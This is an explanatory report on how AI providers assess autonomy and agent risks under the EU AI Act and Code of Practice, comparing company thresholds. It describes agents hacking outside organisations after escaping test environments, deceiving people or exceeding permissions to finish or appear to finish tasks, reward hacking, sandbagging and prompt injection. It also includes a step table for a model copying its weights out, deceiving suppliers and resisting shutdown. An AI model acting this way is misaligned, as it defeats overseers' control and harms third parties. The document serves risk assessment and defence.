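# Assessing the risks of autonomous capability and agentic use in general-purpose AI models

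## What is assessed, by whom, and why

General-purpose AI models, such as those in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from summarising a contract to writing software. The companies that develop the most capable models, called providers in European law, assess each one for the severe harm it could cause or contribute to, and use the result to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Part of the assessment covers what a model can do when no person directs each step (its autonomy), and what can go wrong when customers or the provider's own staff give it whole tasks. In the European Union, providers of the most capable models have had a legal duty to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, has been able to enforce that duty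 since August 2026.

### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or send an email. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes software called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The resulting agent can use these tools over many steps to pursue a goal with little human direction.

For example, an engineer gives a coding agent access to a company's code repository, a terminal (a window for typed commands) and the internet, and asks it in one sentence to find out why the checkout page rejects some postcodes. The scaffold sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model returns text naming a command, such as a search for the file that checks postcodes. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to a running record and sends the record back to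 the model, which returns the next command. Over an hour, the agent might read forty files, look up some documentation online, change six lines, run the company's tests, find that two fail and change the lines again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

The model in that loop may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but with different software around it and the access that software provides. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that agents are being used in research, software engineering, robotic control and customer service.

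### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is something a model can do. The model behind the coding agent may be able to find a security hole in a server and write a program to exploit it, even if no one ever asks it to.

A propensity is something a model tends to do. Suppose the company's tests fail because the agent lacks a password. One model will usually stop and ask the engineer, while another that may be just as good at programming will usually search the neighbouring folders for a password and use it.

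An affordance is something the setting allows, such as the tools, accounts and computing power the agent can use, or how closely anyone monitors it. For example, the second model's habit does no damage when the neighbouring folders contain no password.

The same model, with identical weights, can pose different risks depending on how it is deployed. In one setting, an agent works on a copy of a code repository inside an isolated machine with no internet connection, and an engineer reviews every change before it goes live. The likely worst outcome is a bad patch that the engineer misses. In another setting, a hundred copies of the agent run at once with administrator privileges and access to the internet and the live customer database, and their changes go live overnight without review. Those agents could wipe the database, send the source code to a stranger, or follow instructions that someone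 has left for them on a web page.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a set of voluntary commitments that independent experts drafted for providers. Its Safety and Security chapter (here called the Code) lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk, and it distinguishes between closely related items. It classes the ability to use tools as a capability but access to tools as an affordance, and the ability to evade human oversight as a capability but the level of that oversight as an affordance. It classes unreliable performance as a propensity.

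In practice the categories overlap. Better tools and more computing power raise what a model can do, and a change in the scaffold's instructions can shift what it tends to do. A test result therefore describes a model in a particular scaffold with particular permissions, and testing a model without internet access shows fairly little about an agent that has it.

### Two families of risk

In one family of risks, the model is capable enough to cause severe harm on its own. It might copy itself to servers outside its provider's control, sabotage the safety research its provider has given it, or carry out AI research without people and so speed up the arrival of even stronger models. The most extreme risk is loss of control, which in the Code means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model too weak to do these things poses no such risk, whatever its tendencies,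 so the simplest reassurance is to prove that the model can't do them. Testers have to establish an upper bound on the model's abilities by bringing out the best it can do, and then argue that this is not enough to cause such harm.

The other family covers a deployed agent that goes wrong in more ordinary ways. It may make a mistake, such as wiping a live database that is documented as a test database. An outsider may hijack it by planting instructions in a web page or bug report that it will read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or its user may misuse it, for example to attack another company's servers. Many of these failures do not require extraordinary ability, so an upper bound on capability is of little use here. The assessor instead needs to know how often the agent fails on realistic tasks, with the permissions it will have in deployment, while a determined attacker is trying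 to mislead it.

Greater capability can both reduce and increase this second risk. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people then tend to give it longer tasks and wider access, and anyone who hijacks it gains a more capable tool.

Bengio and colleagues sort the harms differently, grouping unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions and keeping malicious use separate. That is a reasonable way to classify harms, but it is less useful for planning tests, because questions about reliability and loss of control need very different evidence to settle them.

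Real incidents can belong to both families. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). These cases raised the question of models escaping their test environments. Such an escape requires both a model with real hacking ability and a test environment with a way out.

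### From voluntary tests to enforcement

Tests for autonomy go back to early 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it let the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and gather money and computing power. The testers found the model ineffective at this. The same team, which later became the independent organisation METR, published a set of twelve autonomy tasks in August 2023. Its agents completed only the easiest ones.

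Within months, companies followed with provider frameworks, which are standing policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both linked levels of capability to the safeguards a model would need, and both included autonomy among the capabilities to watch. The companies wrote these commitments themselves and could change them. The practice still spread. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

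The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turned part of this practice into law. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Under the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to these models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the Act leaves fairly open how providers should do this. The Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the detail.

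For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended when enforcement, which can include fines, began on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

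The agents under assessment have changed a great deal over the same years. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability, though the model occasionally misread subtle instructions. In November, METR (2026) judged the later Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

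These findings are more compatible than they may seem, because agents do best where a computer can check the answer, and much office work can't be checked that way. Tests are starting to become too easy to show assessors the limits of what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

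### Models, systems and providers in EU law

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The Act places some duties on model providers and others on system providers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty in drawing this line to older terms that fit current language models badly.

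The European Commission explains in its guidance on the Act that agents are not a separate legal category. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, so the rules for both apply. The Code is addressed only to providers of models, but its signatories also accept that their assessments should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build around the model (its scaffold) and the computing power the model may have in use.

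If a small firm buys access to a model and builds the postcode-fixing agent on it, the firm provides the system, and the Code does not apply to the firm. The model's provider has to anticipate such a product without having designed it, and perhaps without knowing it exists.

The Safety and Security chapter applies to few companies, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the criteria. A provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model is in the most capable class, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.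 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, partly on the basis of the model's level of autonomy or its use of tools. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. Free and open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the same duties. According to CSET, signatories are presumed to comply with the Act, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

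The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This gap matters for agents because one that breaks out of a laboratory test could be running on such a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the 2026 hacking incidents. Signatories of the Code have less room to argue that it does not, because they have agreed that assessment should continue throughout a model's life, including its development before release.

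### The steps of an assessment

Under the Code, a provider must complete a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market, with lighter checks along the way. The work runs roughly in this order, though providers often have to go back:

1. Decide what could go wrong. The provider writes scenarios that lead from the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances to severe harm, and works out which tests bear on them.
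2. Set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the provider must act, and decide how much risk is acceptable before the results come in.
3. Measure how long a task the model can complete alone.
4. Test for the capabilities behind the gravest scenarios: automating AI research, self-replication and sabotage.
5. Test the agent with the tools, permissions and hostile material it will meet in use.
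6. Check whether the results can be trusted, including whether the model showed its full ability and whether it recognised that it was in a test.
7. Choose safeguards and test whether they work. If the remaining risk is still too high, add to them and assess again.
8. Write up the case for release, with the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the decision.
9. Have outside experts run tests of their own and review the provider's case.
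10. Submit the assessment to the regulator, answer its questions, and reopen the work when the model, its uses or the evidence changes.

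## Deciding what could go wrong and what to test

A provider cannot test a model for everything, so before testing starts it has to decide which harms are serious enough to look for and how the model might cause them. Under the European Commission's Code, the provider first identifies the systemic risks its model poses. It then writes scenarios for each risk, in whatever number and detail it judges appropriate.

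### Identifying the risks

Every provider's list includes four risks, whatever its model can do: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Loss of control and cyberattacks depend most directly on autonomy.

The provider must also look for other risks. It starts from broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and checks whether each possible risk is specific to the most capable models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. It also considers how fast the harm would unfold and whether anyone could reverse it. A fault that makes an agent wipe one customer's database would probably not qualify, but the same fault in an agent used by ten thousand companies might.

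Much of the evidence at this stage comes from sources other than the model itself. The Code's suggestions include incident databases, studies of rival models, forecasts and interviews with experts. Incidents are useful because they show what planning missed. Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 strengthening the security of its training systems and internal agents. The company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In July it reported three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet from a misconfigured third-party test environment and gained access to real computer systems.

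The Code uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer steer or stop a model. This can happen without the model wanting anything. The Code lists several possible origins, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models.

Providers can draw on the Code's list of risk sources when they write their scenarios. The capabilities that concern autonomy include tool use, evading oversight, operating without direction, planning over long periods, self-replication and automating AI research. The propensities include power-seeking, collusion with other models and disregard for the law. The affordances include the level of human oversight, access to computing power and the ease of running many copies. Each scenario has to show how several sources combine to cause harm, because a source is not yet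 a risk by itself. Long-term planning, for example, is part of what makes an agent useful.

### The main scenarios

Company frameworks divide these dangers differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI formally tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, alongside biological and chemical capabilities. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI put long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) into a separate research category, for which it was still developing scenarios and tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company's criteria require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The measurability criterion is awkward because the lack of a good test for self-replication does not make it any safer.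 The Code requires signatories to analyse loss of control in every case, even if it is hard to measure.

Four scenarios cover most of what could go wrong. One is sabotage inside an AI company by a misaligned model, meaning a model whose behaviour or goals depart from what its developers intended. It might skew the results of safety research or leave a hole in the code for a later model to exploit. This could happen only if the company relies heavily on the model, gives it access to sensitive systems and does not check its work closely, and if the model is skilled enough to do lasting damage unnoticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, allows that the cause could be persistent dangerous goals, goals that appear only in some situations, or innocent mistakes at a critical moment. Anthropic judged that some of its models already had the necessary access and a moderate capacity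 for autonomous work, so its case for safety had to rest partly on how the models behave and how poorly they hide what they do. Harm that people deliberately cause needs separate scenarios, and Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) excluded it from the analysis of sabotage.

In the second scenario, models take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. For this to happen, they must be able to do most of what a strong research team does, and the extra effort must produce faster progress, which is not guaranteed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) points out that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Even if the models behaved well, harm could follow if safeguards fell behind or if one government or company gained an overwhelming lead. Harm could also follow if the models doing the research had dangerous goals.

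Showing that a model cannot replace a whole research staff is not enough to rule out this scenario. A company whose researchers work three times as fast may face much of the same danger while still employing all of them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation, and that objection seems right.

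A model could also copy itself to outside computers and get the money and computing power to keep running. It would need access to its own weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), a way to move them, and somewhere to run them.

The remaining scenario is an autonomous cyberattack. The Code's definition focuses on models that help malicious people, who might use an agent to find security holes, write programs to exploit them and attack many targets at once. But the incidents of summer 2026 showed that an agent can attack real systems when nobody intends it to. An autonomous attack requires serious hacking ability and a connection to a real target, plus either a malicious user or a tendency to break through obstacles to a task. In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic found signs of that tendency, which it called recklessness. It also suspected that its models, which had been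 told the environment was simulated, used motivated reasoning to explain away evidence that it was real.

### Working through one scenario

In the Code, risk modelling means setting out the pathways by which a risk could become harm. For example, a model working as a coding agent inside the company that developed it could copy itself and end up running on rented servers beyond the company's control. The table breaks this pathway into steps and gives a test for each.

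| Step | Capability | Propensity | Affordance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent tries to copy itself | Can work out that its weights exist somewhere and plan how to get them | Takes actions that nobody authorised | Long runs with little human review | Realistic tasks that offer a chance to overstep; review of logs from real use |
| 2. It reaches the weights | Finds and exploits security holes | Uses other people's passwords | A network path to the stored weights | Hacking exercises in a replica of the company's network |
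| 3. It moves them out | Splits up and disguises a very large transfer | Conceals its actions | An outgoing connection with loose limits | Attempts to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size |
| 4. It starts running elsewhere | Obtains money, rents servers and installs itself | Deceives suppliers | Suppliers with weak identity checks | Replication tasks in a simulated cloud service |
| 5. It keeps running | Makes backups, pays its bills and notices investigators | Resists shutdown for weeks | Slow detection and response | Drills in which staff hunt for a planted rogue agent |

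Even then, the copy would have to do something further to cause a catastrophe. But if all five steps are necessary, the probability that one attempt gets through them is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have. No probability is greater than 1, so P cannot exceed the smallest of the five. If the company can show that step 3 succeeds at most once in 1,000 tries, the whole attempt succeeds at most once in 1,000, even if every other step is certain. The assessor can then concentrate on the step that is easiest to rule out convincingly.

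For step 3, that evidence might come from the company's network instead of the model. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so copying several terabytes of weights is slower and easier to notice. If the weights occupied two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, the transfer would take about 23 days. A more capable model could not shorten that without getting around the limit. But proof that today's model fails at step 4 may not hold for the next model.

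The bound holds only for this pathway. If a thief steals the weights, or the provider publishes them, the model does not need steps 2 and 3. Even if escape is ruled out, the model could still run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's own computers, which Anthropic treats as a separate pathway.

Repeated attempts also weaken the bound. If each independent attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But more attempts also give the company more chances to catch one. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic used this argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, mainly for reversible harms. The argument is less reassuring when a single successful copy may be impossible to recall.

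The August report applied similar reasoning to eight pathways, covering sabotage, escape and hidden copies inside the company. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic considered how likely it was, how much harm it would cause and how likely safeguards were to stop it. Staff had already seen some misalignment, so for that kind Anthropic relied on the harm being limited and the safeguards being good. Anthropic was less confident in its safeguards against severe misalignment that nobody had noticed and that affected a model's behaviour everywhere, and relied mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

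Much of this depends on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to secretly undermine oversight. If that is wrong, the company may have both underestimated how common misalignment is and overestimated its safeguards. Multiplying small probabilities together can understate the risk when the same mistake could have made several of them too low.

The list of pathways may also be incomplete. The LessWrong post describes Anthropic's argument on this point as unsatisfying, since it amounted to saying that Anthropic had thought hard and found no other pathways. The Code partly addresses this by requiring some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking a step they have already written down.

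### How likely is loss of control?

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They defined loss of control as systems escaping everyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which is a more demanding definition than the Code's. They found that experts disagree widely about this outcome. Some consider it implausible, others think it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The same month, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible, and the risk from automated research as very low.

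Later evidence has most changed assessments of whether agents will overstep their instructions. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recounts that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

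METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks in order to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which agents covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. METR gave such demonstrations little weight, which is reasonable when estimating how often a behaviour will occur in practice, though a simulation can still show that it is possible.

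An experiment that Anthropic reported in August suggests how such overreach can arise. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to complete its task. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. Badly designed training tasks may therefore lead a model to do serious harm, even if it has no general tendency to seek power.

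By then Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Code accepts estimates of probability and severity in words as well as numbers, so a rating like this can satisfy it. But the words don't show whether the estimated probability doubled or rose a hundredfold.

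The year's evidence makes steps 1 and 2 of the worked scenario look considerably more likely. It provides less information about step 5, the model's ability to survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR's reassuring finding on step 5 dates from early 2026, and companies have since built much stronger models.

### When to test

During development, signatories of the Code run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance and justify in their frameworks. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, a new group of users or a new affordance. For example, a provider could run a short set of hacking tasks each time the training computation doubles, and again before the model first gets internet access. These tests may be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards of rigour. Depending on the results, the provider widens the assessment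 or begins a full one.

In the full assessment before market release, the provider can reuse earlier work that still applies. But an assessment at that point can be too late to address the risk of sabotage or escape from inside the company. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other leading models. Its August report also covered an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2, so a duty that applies at release may never apply to it.

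The Code partly closes this gap. It allows a provider to continue developing or using a model, including for its own work, only if the provider finds the risks acceptable. It also counts AI models among the insiders that a company's security must guard against. But it does not require a full assessment before staff start using a model. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, by which time the model may have been in use for weeks.

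METR argues for periodically assessing a whole company, including its internal models and safeguards, rather than assessing a single model when it is publicly released. The events of the summer support this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve.

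Earlier testing has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and tests adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. An unfinished model may also pass a test that the finished one would fail, so early results quickly go out of date. And testing can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to see its full hacking ability. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to escape the test environment first, under close supervision and without internet access. They should run the hacking tests only after that check. It makes sense to finish those tests before employees give the model wide permissions in their own systems.

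## Setting thresholds and deciding what risk is acceptable

Once a provider has written its scenarios, it has to decide which test results would make it act. It should decide this before anyone sees the results, because a company that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model has strong reasons to interpret a worrying score generously. Most frameworks therefore set thresholds in advance. Thresholds are the first shared element listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' frameworks.

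### What the Code requires

Commitment 4 of the Code sets the requirements for systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for thresholds. The provider must define each tier in measurable terms based on the model's capabilities, and may add the model's propensities or an estimate of risk. Each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so a provider whose model reaches the highest tier must define another.

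A tier for loss of control has to be testable, so "the model is dangerously autonomous" would not qualify. A provider could instead use "the model completes half of a set of replication tasks in a simulated cloud service", but would still have to justify choosing half. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks on every provider's list. For other risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider also describes the safeguards it expects to need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one.

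The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two companies could sign it, accept quite different amounts of risk and both justify their choice. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but has no official figure to compare it with.

As written, the rule allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must bring them to an acceptable level before continuing. It may have to hold the model back, restrict who can use it or withdraw it from the market. It must also add safeguards and then repeat the assessment.

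When a provider judges whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment (such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability) and people getting around safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the model under test can complete 10-hour tasks. If the testers think better elicitation might have raised that result by half, and better scaffolds might then double it before the next assessment, the adjusted figure is 10 × 1.5 × 2 = 30 hours, which is still below the tier. A model that could complete 15-hour tasks would have an adjusted figure of 45 hours, so the provider should treat it as having reached the tier.

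Anthropic's first policy set a fixed margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish such a buffer. It dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise one. The Code's margin has no number either, so a reviewer should ask what each allowance is based on.

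In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much, for example by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of damage. A capability threshold states what a model must not be able to do without stronger safeguards. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended deciding on an acceptable level of risk, using it to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A company that hasn't decided what level of risk is acceptable can still test its models, but it can't explain why it set its capability threshold where it did.

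### The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework containing them because it expected coming models to need a broader approach.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April, centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. It also merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack. For the research levels, the table uses the wording of version 3.0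 (September 2025).

| Company | Autonomy thresholds | What the company does on reaching them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *High-stakes misalignment:* people rely heavily on the models, which have wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for autonomy and subterfuge to make irreversible sabotage plausible. *Automated R&D:* models could replace all its researchers, or the pace of AI progress doubles | Reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk. For automated R&D, also carries out ambitious security projects, logs all critical development work and tests alignment systematically |
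| OpenAI | *High:* the model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical:* a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | High: stronger security. Critical: halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | *Acceleration:* use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. *Automation:* the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Reviews a written safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use at advanced levels |

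OpenAI and Anthropic use similar terms, but their definitions differ more than those terms suggest. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024, while Anthropic's requires a doubling, so a doubling could cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's High threshold requires only a very good assistant, a much weaker condition than replacing a whole research staff.

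Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes misalignment depends partly on a model's affordances, so a model can cross it when staff give it new permissions, even if its capabilities have not changed. This fits the risk well, but the company must track how it uses its models and what permissions it gives them as closely as it tracks their test scores.

The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, which creates a practical problem for Anthropic. The company had already placed some models in the high-stakes category in February 2026. In a November filing to investors, it announced that it had also met the automated-research threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met this threshold, so there was still a tier above that model. A successor that meets the threshold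 will need a new tier, which Anthropic may define outside its policy, because it deals with legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

There are two ways to meet this threshold. One is for the models to be able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count. The factor of five makes sense because a company might pay that much for work that continues day and night, and because the price of running a given model tends to fall.

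The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities to advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continues, will lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling the pace by buying more chips and hiring more people would not meet the condition.

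Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a combined gain of

3 × 3 = 9.

Gains of this kind multiply from year to year, so two normal years bring

9 × 9 = 81.

The threshold is therefore an 81-fold gain in one year. Someone who heard only the word "double" might have expected 18.

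Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. Suppose that AI tools make every researcher twice as productive and that algorithms then improve exactly twice as fast, by a factor of 3² = 9 in a year. Computing power still grows threefold, because the supply of chips has not changed. The combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81, or two years of normal progress, with the same chips, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic improvement in one.

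Even that is generous, since researchers also need computing power for experiments, and they may have to wait for the same machines to test twice as many ideas. If doubling productivity sped up algorithmic progress by only 40%, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3^1.4, or about 4.7, and the total gain would be about 14-fold, which is 1.2 times the normal pace. An assessor should not conclude that a company is near this threshold because its engineers reportedly produce twice as much code.

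Anthropic reached this definition after several attempts. In May 2025 it used the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. It estimated that each year computing power had grown 4.2-fold, algorithms had improved 2.8-fold, and improvements after training had added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant a gain of roughly a thousandfold. Readers of the February 2026 version could not tell whether doubling applied to capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

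A further revision in July dealt with a harder case, in which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the observed pace stays the same. This could happen if a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI systems doing research made up the whole loss. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway one. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

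The baseline remains the weakest part of the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI help, so two careful teams can disagree about whether the pace has doubled. Such a disagreement arose in the autumn, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the company's private figures implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

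### How self-replication dropped out

The earliest autonomy threshold was based on a model's ability to copy itself and keep running. Under Anthropic's September 2023 policy, stricter safeguards applied automatically once a model reached a set level of autonomous replication and adaptation.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, after deciding that replication at the level it had first considered did not call for those safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint would lead only to further tests and faster preparation. A model would reach it by carrying out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic used these tasks as an indirect measure of replication, on the theory that a model that fails at them could not earn money and use it to run copies of itself in an operation that is hard to shut down.

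The policy still included the checkpoint in May 2025, but the current version has neither the checkpoint nor a separate threshold for replication. Anthropic now treats escape and hidden copies as pathways in its misalignment analysis. OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it put replication among its research categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported.

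Anthropic had good reasons to drop the checkpoint. Models now finish software tasks much longer than eight hours, so passing it is weak evidence that a model could survive on rented servers. Whether a copy gets out also depends heavily on the company's security. But without the checkpoint, no stated level of replication ability would by itself oblige Anthropic to act. A signatory of the Code still needs a measurable tier for loss of control, and replication is one of the easier parts of that risk to measure. For instance, a tier could begin where a model in a realistic simulation succeeds in half its attempts to rent servers, install a copy of itself and pay the bills for a month.

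### Fixed thresholds or a reasoned case

Anthropic's older policies required specific safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold. Under the May 2025 version, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to protect its weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain in writing how it had dealt with misalignment. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI development, the company had to protect the weights against states too. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

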